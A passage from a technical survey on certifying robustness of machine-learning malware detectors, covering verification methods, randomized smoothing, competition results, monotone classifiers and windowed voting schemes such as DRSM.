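For the lower line, the verifier can use ReLU(z) ≥ αz with any α between 0 and 1, and some verifiers search for the α that gives the best final bound.

The input x = (0.6, 0.5) shows the effect, with changes of up to 0.1 as before. Its score is again 1.0, but x1 − x2 now lies in [−0.1, 0.3], so the second ReLU may be on either side of its bend. The upper line is h2 ≤ 0.75(x1 − x2) + 0.075. Substituting this into the score gives

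score ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.75(x1 − x2) − 0.075 = 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 − 0.075.

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.75, at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.4. This is above 0.7, so the verifier has proved robustness. Intervals would give a minimum of only 0.6, which is too low to prove it.

Interval propagation and linear relaxation both compute with a whole set of inputs at once. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, classifies these techniques as abstraction-based, or approximate, verification. They are sound because the range of scores they compute contains every score the detector can produce for those inputs, but incomplete because the range may also contain scores it cannot produce.

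### Complete search

The true minimum score for x = (0.6, 0.5) is 0.8, above the bound of 0.75 from linear relaxation. If the threshold were 0.78, linear relaxation would return "unknown" even though the input is robust. A complete verifier can settle such cases by checking the two sides of the bend separately.

If x1 − x2 is zero or more, the score is 2·x2, which is at least 0.8. If x1 − x2 is negative, h2 is zero and the score is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.9. These are the only two cases, and the score is above 0.78 in both, so the proof is complete. The table gives the minimum score that each method can prove.

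| Method | x = (1, 0.5) | x = (0.6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Complete search | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Branch and bound applies this splitting to larger networks. The verifier computes a quick bound, often by linear relaxation. If the bound is too loose to prove safety, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input can have either sign, splits the problem into two cases and computes a new bound for each. It drops every case it can prove safe and splits the others again. In the worst case the number of cases doubles with every such ReLU, so 30 of them could produce more than a billion cases. Good bounds let the verifier drop most cases early.

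Mixed-integer programming leaves the search to a general optimisation program. Each uncertain ReLU gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, together with the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These constraints force h to equal z when a is 1 and to equal zero when a is 0. The program then minimizes the score subject to all the constraints.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) treats the same problem as a question of logic. The verifier describes the network, the permitted changes and the condition "the score is 0.7 or less" as one set of constraints, then looks for values that satisfy them all. Any such values are an adversarial example, and if the verifier proves that none exist, the input is robust. When one combination of choices leads to a contradiction, the SMT solver records the reason and skips other combinations that would fail in the same way.

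Current verifiers combine these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear relaxation with branch and bound, as well as mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, adds the SMT technique of learning from contradictions.

### Randomized smoothing

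Randomized smoothing only needs to run the classifier, whereas the methods so far analyse the inside of the network. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a certificate for this vote when the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve). The certificate applies to any classifier that can handle noisy inputs, including the decision trees common in malware detection.

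Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The vote cannot change within the L2 radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard Gaussian is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With only two labels, pB equals 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). If σ = 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies are labelled malicious, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

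For a given change to the input, the proof considers the worst classifier consistent with the observed pA, which has a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. Moving the input a distance d towards the boundary lowers the share of malicious votes from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers it from 90% to about 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, a tie. Any other classifier with the same pA would keep at least as many malicious votes. The bound is tight, so nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

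Cohen and colleagues used smoothing on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, and certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence had proved feasible on that dataset. But the radius is small for an image with about 150,000 colour values. Within it, an attacker could change one value by half its range, or all of them by about a third of one brightness step.

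The same calculation applies to malware features. If EMBER's 2,381 features are suitably rescaled, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.64 in a single feature or about 0.013 in every feature. Padding a file alters many features at once, so it can easily exceed such a radius.

Ordinary Gaussian noise certifies only round regions, in which the permitted change is the same in every direction. Attackers can usually change some features more than others. For example, an attacker may be able to increase a file's size freely but have little influence on another feature. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify regions of other shapes. Gaussian noise makes little sense for raw bytes, whose values have no natural order, so smoothing for executable files relies on other random changes, such as deleting bytes.

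### How sampling limits the certified radius

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a realistic classifier, because that would require classifying every possible noisy copy. The certification program instead classifies a limited number of copies and computes a lower confidence bound for pA, a value that exceeds the true pA only with a small, chosen error probability. It then uses this bound in place of pA in the formula.

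This caps the radius even when every copy gets the same label. If the true probability is p, the chance that n copies all agree is pⁿ. With an error probability of 0.001, the lower bound is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.001, so the largest radius that the program can certify is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)).

The bound on pA is about 0.966 for 200 copies and about 0.9993 for 10,000. The table gives the resulting caps for σ = 0.25.

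| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in computing raises the cap on the certified radius by less than the one before. A detector with a maximum certified radius of 0.80 may therefore be robust beyond that radius, since the cap could come from the number of samples. Doubling the noise level σ doubles the cap, but it usually lowers accuracy because the classifier has to recognise malware through more noise.

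The error probability applies to each certificate separately. A company that certified a million files at an error probability of 0.001 should expect up to 1,000 certificates to use an overestimate of pA. Some of those files may still be robust to the stated radius, but the proof doesn't cover them. The certificate also applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so it doesn't hold if the company deploys the original classifier alone.

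### What verifiers can handle

The best public evidence on the scale of verifiers comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on the same questions with the same time limits. Each question combines a network with a property to prove, such as robustness around one image. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven took part in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

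The table shows how it did on four sets of questions from 2026.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 proved |
| MalBeWare, malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 of 150 proved, 29 counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 proved |
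| Collins Aerospace benchmark | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 of 6 counterexamples |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 61.5% of those about transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformer questions were also harder because the benchmark's organisers had removed those that a simple method could answer, while some of the VGGNet16 questions allowed only one pixel to change.

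The malware benchmark looks easy for current tools. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, settled 149 of the 150 verification problems by trying a standard attack and then linear relaxation, without branch and bound. The competition report does not explain which changes the benchmark permits, so the result shows that verifiers can handle malware classifiers of this size, but not that such classifiers resist realistic evasion.

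Other networks remain difficult even when their developers trained them specifically for certification. A test of six such image classifiers gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each question, and it still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000. This also makes it harder to compare networks. Two of them classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 2 steps out of 255:

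| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Questions that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider version | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network has a lower certified accuracy, but it may not be less robust, because the verifier's time limit could account for the whole difference. If all the images on which the verifier timed out were robust, the wider network's accuracy under the best permitted attack would be almost 75%, and the standard network's would be below 73%.

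A sound method can also produce wrong answers if its implementation has a bug or makes rounding errors. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN with one such answer, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple check for a claimed proof. A valid counterexample settles a disagreement between tools, but if no tool finds one, a false proof can go unnoticed. For example, ACT reported all 200 transformer questions as proved, 77 more than the winner, but the benchmark contains few known counterexamples that could expose a mistake. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that others can check.

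For malware detectors that read raw bytes, input length may be a bigger obstacle to proving robustness than the number of parameters. MalConv reads up to about two million bytes, roughly 500 times as many inputs as the malware classifiers in the competition. The competition's only networks with inputs of comparable size were in the Collins Aerospace benchmark, where tools found counterexamples for all six questions. These results show that tools can find errors in networks with such large inputs, but not that they can prove those networks robust.

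## Can a detector be built so that whole kinds of change never help the attacker?

Developers can design a detector so that adding content to a file never lowers its score. An attacker can then add a megabyte of harmless-looking material, or a hundred, and a file that the detector flagged before will still be flagged. Researchers call such a detector monotone. If f(x) is the score for the feature vector x, the requirement is

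f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′ in every entry.

Monotonicity is a global property, meaning it holds for every possible input, including malware that nobody has written yet. Unlike most certificates for single files, it has no limit on the size of the attacker's change. It often needs no verifier, because it can follow directly from how the detector computes its score. But it doesn't help with malware that the detector misses from the start.

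A small example shows the benefit and the drawback. A detector adds 2 points if a program encrypts files and 1 point if it has no digital signature. It subtracts 1.5 points if the program contains text typical of installers, and it flags any program that scores 2 or more.

| Program | Score with the negative weight | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned malware that encrypts files | 3, flagged | 3, flagged |
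| The same malware with installer text added | 1.5, not flagged | 3, flagged |
| Benign unsigned installer that encrypts files | 1.5, not flagged | 3, flagged |

Removing the negative weight stops the attack but creates a false positive. Any detector that uses only these three features and catches the altered malware must also flag the benign installer, because the two have the same feature vector.

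### Non-negative networks and monotone trees

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to full-size detectors by setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. A linear detector of this kind flags a file when w·x ≥ |b|, where w holds the weights and b is a negative constant. Features typical of benign software still influence b during training, but they can't lower a file's score afterwards.

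The restriction suits MalConv because each of its filters passes on only its strongest response. Bytes added at the end of a file don't change the responses to earlier bytes, so the strongest response should stay the same or rise. If the later layers have no negative weights, the score can't fall either.

To test this, the researchers assumed an attacker who knows everything about the detector and can add an unused section of any length. They also tested a simpler detector that looks for particular six-byte sequences.

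| Detector | Evasion rate with added content | Detection rate on unaltered malware | Accuracy on unaltered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 97.2% | 94.1% |
| Non-negative MalConv | 0.6% | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Byte sequences | 100% | 98.7% | 95.5% |
| Non-negative byte sequences | 0% | 88.5% | 91.1% |

The remaining 0.6% revealed a flaw in how MalConv handles short files, which it pads with a special value. Both versions of the network treated this padding as a slight sign of malware, probably because the malicious training files were smaller on average. Adding a section, even one containing only random bytes, replaces some of the padding and so lowers the score. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the padding's learned numbers to zero.

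Non-negative MalConv may have other weaknesses, as *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites several studies that found it still vulnerable to added bytes. The Mal2GCN detector examines which functions in a program call which others, so bytes that no function uses have little effect. To resist harmless code added inside functions, it needed non-negative weights in both parts of its network, not just one.

The method also requires a single score for maliciousness. Many networks with several classes end with softmax, a step in which raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others. An attacker can then make "malicious" less probable by raising the score for "benign", without lowering the score for "malicious". Fleshman and colleagues cite a proof that any non-negative network with softmax has an equivalent network without the restriction, so non-negative weights guarantee nothing in networks that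 use softmax.

The non-negative versions missed more than 11% of unaltered malware, compared with less than 3% for the originals. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because the original detectors fail almost completely under attack. However, the paper's accuracy, precision and detection figures imply false positive rates of roughly 7% to 10% for all four detectors. The loss in detection could be quite different at the 0.1% false positive limit common in malware detection.

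Decision trees can be monotone too. If a tree splits on whether a program has more than five suspicious functions, the "yes" branch must never lead to a lower score than the "no" branch. If every tree follows this rule for every feature, the sum of their scores is also monotone.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues trained a monotone malware detector in 2018. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that it had a temporal detection rate of 62% on more than 1.1 million programs, and that the monotone rule had lowered this rate by 13%. The temporal detection rate measures how well a detector trained on older files recognises newer ones.

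### Which features can an attacker only raise?

A monotone classifier is not enough if adding content to a file can lower the values of its features. For example, if 10 of the 100 characters of readable text in a file are slashes, adding 100 characters that aren't slashes lowers the proportion of slashes from 10% to 5%. EMBER contains many such proportions. A count of slashes would avoid this problem because adding content can't lower it.

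Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the full requirement. They write P ≤_M P′ if the attacker can turn program P into P′ using a set M of permitted changes. A detector with threshold τ is robust if

P ≤_M P′ and f(φ(P)) ≥ τ together imply f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

If no permitted change can lower any feature in φ, and f is monotone, the detector is robust however many changes the attacker makes. Conversely, every robust detector amounts to a preprocessing function followed by a monotone function.

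The converse holds because, in the extreme case, the preprocessing function can be the robust detector itself, returning 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. No permitted change can lower this value from 1 to 0, so the monotone function can return it unchanged. Developers therefore exclude no robust detector by limiting themselves to this form, but the result doesn't provide a way to find a useful preprocessing function.

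One option is to choose the features by hand. Gimenez and colleagues selected 40 whose values are difficult to lower without the program's source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. The assumption that attackers lack the source code may hold for criminals who buy ready-made malware, but not for those who write it. The guarantee therefore depends on an up-to-date assessment of what attackers can do.

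Their other option, ERDALT, learns the preprocessing from examples of attacks. Suppose two system functions do the same job, so an attacker can replace either with the other. Each replacement lowers one function's count by 1 and raises the other's by 1, so either count can fall. But their sum stays the same, so a monotone detector can safely use it.

ERDALT looks for such combinations with a linear layer L, followed by a monotone network. For each example attack, training computes the change in the features, δ = φ(P′) − φ(P), and penalises the layer if any entry of L(δ) is negative. Because L is linear, the effects of several changes add up:

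L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ).

If every term on the right is zero or more, no sequence of these changes can lower the inputs to the monotone network. This is a proof only if the list of possible δ is finite and known during training, and L satisfies the condition for all of them. In practice, ERDALT is trained on only a sample of attacks. The same change can also shift the features by different amounts in different programs. For example, adding 1,000 bytes changes the byte proportions of a small file much more than those of a large one. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust, not certified.

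They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had recognised. The table gives the share of files that the detector still caught under all eight attacks, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
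| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Random forest | EMBER features that the example attacks never lowered | 95.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary network | 40 chosen by hand | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |

On EMBER's features, the monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one. Adding the linear layer raised its resistance from 71.5% to 96.0%, so ERDALT's preprocessing helps. But a random forest that simply left out the features the example attacks had lowered did better on both measures.

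Of the detectors in the table, only the monotone network with hand-chosen features comes with a proof, and its AUC is by far the lowest. The ordinary network with the same features also resisted every attack, but a stronger attack might succeed. The test was fairly weak, since each attack had 60 seconds per file and could use only the detector's output. Even with no evasions among 200 files, the true evasion rate for these attacks could be as high as about 1.5%.

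### Certified insertions and deletions in PDF files

Developers may also want guarantees against deletion, as in PDF malware detection. Chen and colleagues' detector uses 3,514 features, each recording whether a particular path occurs in the document's tree of objects. A path might lead from the root to the pages, or to a script that runs when the document opens.

They measure the distance between two documents by counting the subtrees directly under the root that differ. Adding a thousand pages changes only the "pages" subtree, so the distance is 1, whereas L2 or edit distance would be huge. The "pages" subtree alone has 1,195 features, each present or absent, which gives 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations.

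Chen and colleagues define two basic properties, subtree insertion and subtree deletion. These require a malicious PDF to remain classified as malicious after any insertion or any deletion, respectively, within one subtree. Both properties include some changes that a real attacker couldn't use because they would break the malware. Chen and colleagues also define versions that allow changes in more subtrees, up to insertions in all 42.

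Training enforces the properties as follows:

1. For a malicious training file, the program marks the features that the attacker may change. An insertion can turn zeros into ones within the chosen subtree, and a deletion can turn ones into zeros.
2. It gives each of these features the range from 0 to 1 and leaves the others fixed.
3. It carries the ranges through the network with symbolic intervals, a form of linear relaxation, and bounds the worst score that any permitted change can produce.
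4. It adjusts the network to reduce its ordinary error and this worst-case error together.

Unlike adversarial training, this method accounts for all permitted changes. For each kind of change, the table gives the share of malicious test PDFs with a proof.

| Detector | False positive rate | Deletion in 1 subtree | Insertion in 1 subtree | Deletion in 2 subtrees | Insertion in all 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
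| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% |
| Trained for deletion and insertion in 1 subtree | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% |
| Trained for these and for insertion in all 42 | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.99% |
| 100 monotone trees | 1.78% | 7.67% | 99.04% | 0% | 99.04% |

The second detector has useful guarantees against both kinds of change, but its false positive rate is eight times that of the ordinary network. On the 2,698 benign test files, it raises about 15 false alarms instead of 2. Protecting against insertions everywhere increases the number to about 50. Malicious files with unlimited insertions can look very similar to benign ones, so a detector that must flag all such malicious files will probably flag more benign files too.

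The second detector's 0% under insertions everywhere reflects a real weakness, not just loose bounds. When Chen and colleagues allowed insertions in 41 or 42 subtrees, a gradient attack in feature space evaded the detector on every test file. With insertions limited to one subtree, the attack succeeded in only 0.03% of cases, so the detector's true robustness could be well above the certified 91.86%.

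An adversarially trained network in the same study shows why attack results alone are unreliable. It had no certified robustness to insertions, but it flagged 84.6% of files when the gradient attack could insert in one subtree and 94.7% when it could insert in all 42. More freedom can't make the best possible attack weaker, so the gradient attack must have missed evasive changes available in the 42-subtree setting.

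### Global properties beyond monotonicity

The certified shares in the PDF study apply only to its test files, and an attacker can choose a different starting file for which the property fails. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, therefore train classifiers whose properties hold for every pair of inputs x and x′. The score F(x) is zero or more for a malicious input, and g turns it into a probability. They call a feature "low-cost" if an attacker can change it with almost no effort. Their six properties are:

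- Monotonicity: if x_j ≤ x′_j and all other features are equal, then F(x) ≤ F(x′).
- Stability: if x and x′ differ only in feature j, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c.
- High confidence: if x and x′ differ only in low-cost features and g(F(x)) ≥ δ, then F(x′) ≥ 0.
- Maximum score decrease: if x and x′ differ only in low-cost features, then F(x) − F(x′) ≤ g⁻¹(δ).
- Redundancy: if x and x′ differ only within M groups of low-cost features, at least one group is unchanged and g(F(x)) ≥ δ, then F(x′) ≥ 0.
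- Small neighbourhood: if |x_i − x′_i| ≤ εσ_i for every feature i, where σ_i is the feature's standard deviation, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ cε.

Limiting how far the score can fall is a stricter condition that implies high confidence. With the common choice g(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of about 3.89. If low-cost changes can lower the score by at most 3.89, no input that starts at 3.89 or higher can fall below zero.

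The value of such a guarantee depends on its constants. For Twitter spam accounts, Chen and colleagues set c to 8 in the stability property. Changing one low-cost feature may then lower the score by up to 8, so stability alone protects only accounts that start with a score of at least 8. With the same g, a score of 8 corresponds to a probability above 0.9996.

A detector can also be monotonic in the other direction, so that its score can only fall as a feature rises. For example, more followers can make a Twitter account look less suspicious, because followers cost money. To check such assumptions, the researchers analysed 6,125 posts offering accounts for sale on an underground forum and found that prices rose with the number of followers.

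Their classifier is a set of rules, each of which adds a number to the score if its conditions are met. One part of the training program, the booster, improves accuracy. The other, the fixer, repairs violations of the properties:

1. The booster adds a decision tree to the classifier and converts it to rules.
2. A verifier uses integer linear programming to search for two inputs that violate a property. If no such pair exists, the property holds for all inputs.
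3. If the verifier finds a pair, the fixer turns it into a constraint on the numbers that the rules add.
4. The fixer replaces the yes-or-no conditions with smooth approximations, retrains the classifier under all the constraints so far, and converts it back to exact rules.
5. The verifier checks the new classifier. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until every property holds, and then the booster adds the next tree.

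The paper illustrates this with cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites often run many background tasks at once, so more tasks should never lower the score. The verifier finds that a site with three tasks scores lower than an otherwise identical site with one. The fixer then adds the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂ and retrains, where R₁ is the number that the rules add for one task and R₂ is the number they add for three. The constraint from this one counterexample corrects the order for all inputs that trigger the same rules.

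The loop can fail if the constraints contradict one another, but all 15 classifiers in the study satisfied their specified properties. The table compares some of them with ordinary boosted trees.

| Task | Guaranteed properties | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking | None required | 100% | 0.3% |
| Cryptojacking | Four combined | 100% | 3.2% |
| Twitter spam accounts | None required | 87.0% | 2.3% |
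| Twitter spam accounts | Five combined | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| Twitter spam links | None required | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Twitter spam links | High confidence | 97.6% | 5.4% |

The false positive rate increased about tenfold for cryptojacking and more than threefold for spam links. Training took a median of 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, while ordinary boosted trees took one minute.

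Still, the guarantees reduced detection less than removing all low-cost features, which lowered the detection rate for spam links to 79.9%, compared with 97.6% for the high-confidence classifier. A specialised method is a better choice for developers who need only monotonicity, as monotone boosted trees had higher detection rates and fewer false positives than the booster-fixer classifiers on both Twitter tasks. None of the three datasets contains malware files or network flows, so how much accuracy the guarantees would take from malware and intrusion detectors remains unknown. The malware dataset EMBER has 2,381 features, while the largest of these three has 25.

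### Features that cost different amounts to change

Monotonicity treats raising a feature as free and lowering it as impossible. In reality, many changes are possible but costly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, let developers set separate limits for each feature and direction. The attacker can move feature j anywhere within

[x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j],

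where l_j and h_j are larger for cheaper changes. A spammer can register new domain names cheaply but must pay more to rent servers, so a feature that counts domains gets a wider range than one that counts servers.

These ranges affect where a tree places its thresholds. Suppose a malicious input has a feature value of 0.50, which the attacker can raise by 0.40 but lower by only 0.03. If the tree treats values below 0.55 as malicious, the attacker can raise the value past the threshold. If it treats values above 0.45 as malicious, the attacker can lower the value only to 0.47, which the tree still treats as malicious.

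For each possible threshold, the training program finds the inputs that an attacker could move across it and assigns each one to the side that makes the split worse. It then chooses the threshold that gives the best split with these assignments. The program can't check every combination of assignments because there are too many, so it assigns the inputs one at a time, which is fast but doesn't always find the worst case.

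On Twitter spam links, the best resulting detector raised the total cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of an ordinary one. The researchers measured this with mixed-integer programming, which finds the lowest-cost evasive change to a given input or proves that none exists. The result therefore doesn't depend on how well a particular attack searches, but it covers only the inputs tested and depends on the costs that the developers chose. Wider limits usually lowered accuracy and raised the false positive rate, and they did not always increase robustness.

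### Removal, replacement and packing

Guarantees against added content fail when the attacker can remove what the detector relies on. In the opening example, the malware scores 3 without the negative weight. If the attacker obtains a digital signature, the score falls to 2 and the detector still flags the program. If he instead hides the code that encrypts files, the score falls to 1 and the program passes. Both changes can lower the score even when the detector is monotone.

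Removing features often damages the malware. In the PDF study by Chen and colleagues, an attack in feature space evaded the monotone trees for all 3,416 malicious test files by changing at most 15 features in each. The researchers converted 495 of the altered vectors back into PDFs, and none was still malicious, because the attack had deleted the harmful part. This supports the main argument for monotone detectors, that they force attackers to make riskier changes.

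The researchers designed another attack that avoids this damage by moving the harmful part to a different place in the document, where it still runs. The move deletes some paths in the tree of objects and adds others. The attack checked that each altered PDF remained malicious, and it evaded 100 monotone trees for every file, changing at most ten features.

The detector trained for deletions and for insertions everywhere resisted much better. It still flagged 44% of the files after three weeks of an attack that combined such moves with scattered insertions and deletions. The guarantees against deletion probably helped, although neither the proofs nor the training covered this combination of changes.

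In Windows programs, replacing an instruction with an equivalent one removes the old byte pattern, so a monotone detector that relies on that pattern can miss the program. ERDALT's linear layer can learn to treat the old and new patterns as equivalent, but only if its training examples include that replacement.

Packing is harder to handle. It compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small piece of code that restores the original when the program runs. Static analysis then reveals little of the original code, so many malicious features can disappear at once while the malware keeps working. A detector could count signs of packing as malicious, but legitimate software uses packing too.

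Fleshman and colleagues exclude packing from their threat model, although they note that real malware authors often use it. They suggest applying a non-negative detector to the results of dynamic analysis but do not test this. Dynamic analysis would reveal behaviour that packing hides from static analysis, unless the malware recognises the test environment and behaves harmlessly there.

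## What can be certified about an executable file?

A certificate for an executable file can cover either feature vectors close to the file's own vector or altered versions of the file's bytes. Existing verifiers can certify feature vectors if the network is small, but many of the vectors they cover don't correspond to any real file. Byte-level certificates cover edits that an attacker could make, and the methods below obtain them by changing how the detector reads the file.

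### Certifying feature vectors

Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, verified three small detectors trained on BODMAS, which describes each file with 2,381 features. The simplest detector connects the features directly to the two labels. The other two each have one hidden layer, one with 4 units and the other with 16. All three classify about 99% of unaltered test files correctly.

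The researchers ran two verifiers, NNV and nnenum, on 100 random files, 43% of them malicious. Because the features have very different scales, the permitted change to each is a percentage of its range. If the limit is 0.1%, for example, a feature that runs from 3 to 567 may move by 0.56 in either direction. NNV first tries 500 random vectors from the permitted region and stops if one gets a different label. Otherwise it bounds the network's output for the whole region, first with a quick method and then, if that fails, with a more precise one.

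The table shows what share of the 100 files nnenum certified. Continuous features are calculated values, such as the randomness of a file's bytes. Discrete features are counts, such as the number of imported libraries.

| Features that may change | Limit | No hidden layer | 4 hidden units | 16 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| All | 0.05% | 61% | 73% | 71% |
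| All | 0.1% | 19% | 31% | 34% |
| Continuous and discrete | 0.1% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Discrete only | 1% | 68% | 90% | 92% |
| Continuous only | 10% | 56% | 81% | 82% |

For the simplest detector, a change of 0.1% in all features leaves 19% of the files certified, compared with 96% when only the continuous and discrete features may change. Robinette and colleagues conclude that it matters which features a verifier allows to vary. But much of the difference probably comes from the number of features. Without a hidden layer, the worst fall in the score is

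ε × (|w₁|R₁ + |w₂|R₂ + … ),

where ε is the limit, w the weight of each feature and R its range. Every extra feature adds to this sum or leaves it unchanged. The study lists 5 continuous and 34 discrete features, less than 2% of the vector, so the sum is likely to be far smaller. These 39 features also can't include all 256 byte-value entries in the EMBER format, which change when an attacker pads a file.

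A weak verifier doesn't explain the 19% either. The model has no hidden layer, so a verifier can calculate the worst case exactly, and both tools certified the same share. Nearly all the other 81 files therefore have some vector inside the region that the model mislabels, but these vectors don't necessarily belong to working programs.

### Why the region may contain no other file

The permitted region is a box in which each feature has its own lower and upper limit, and the verifier considers every combination of values. Many points in the box match no real file. A count that may move by 0.56 can't move at all, because it changes only in whole steps. A feature that records whether a file has a debug section is either 0 or 1, so a value of 0.001 has no meaning. Robinette and colleagues recognise this problem with yes-or-no features, and tested groups of features separately because of it.

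Many combinations of feature values do not correspond to any possible file, so a box may contain adversarial vectors but no adversarial file. The box then correctly fails verification, although the detector may be safe against every real change of that size.

The opposite error matters more to a defender, because ordinary changes to a file can move its vector outside the box. Suppose zeros make up 40% of a one-megabyte program and the box allows this proportion to change by at most 0.1 percentage points. Adding about 2,500 bytes that contain no zeros lowers the proportion to 39.9%. Any more padding takes the file outside the box, and an attacker can easily add a thousand times as much. A small box therefore rarely covers every vector that real attacks can produce, which a proof about real files would have to do.

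The same study verified image classifiers on Malimg, a collection of 9,339 greyscale images of malware from 25 families. The researchers reduced each image to 64 × 64 pixels and let every pixel change by up to 1, 2 or 3 steps out of 255. For the simplest classifier, nnenum certified 90%, 86% and 82% of 125 images at these limits. At two steps, NNV certified none of the five images from the Autorun.K family for any of the three classifiers, but all five from several other families.

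These results have little bearing on evasion. Every image in Malimg shows malware, so a classifier's mistake is to pick the wrong family, not to label malware as benign. After the reduction, each pixel stands for about 60 bytes of a 250 KB program. Inserting one byte near the start shifts all the later bytes, which can change many pixels by far more than three steps.

### Voting over fixed windows

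*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) certifies a detector that reads raw bytes by limiting how much any one part of the file can influence the decision. The detector divides a two-megabyte input into windows of equal length, runs MalConv on each window separately and returns the majority label. It pads shorter files and ignores anything beyond two megabytes. During training, each window gets the whole file's label, even if the window contains nothing harmful.

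The method adapts derandomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi developed for images in which an attacker can alter one patch. Randomized smoothing estimates its vote from a sample of noisy copies. This detector has at most 24 windows to classify, so it counts every vote exactly and its certificate holds with certainty.

Suppose 17 of 24 windows vote "malicious" and 7 vote "benign". If an attacker flips four of the malicious votes, the result is 13 to 11 and the label stays the same. Flipping five gives a 12 to 12 tie. The certificate therefore covers any changes within four windows. DRSM counts ties as malicious, so the malicious label in this example holds even if five windows change, while a benign label with 17 votes is guaranteed to hold only for changes in up to four.

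The number of windows translates into a number of bytes as follows. To touch five windows of length w, an unbroken run must include at least one byte of the first window, all of the next three and one byte of the fifth. That takes 3w + 2 bytes, so a run of up to 3w + 1 bytes touches at most four windows. With 24 windows, w is about 87,400 bytes and the run can be about 262,000 bytes long. Saha and colleagues use the slightly more cautious formula

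Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1,

where p is the length of the run, Δ the largest number of windows it may touch, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For four windows, this gives 3w bytes, one less than the exact limit.

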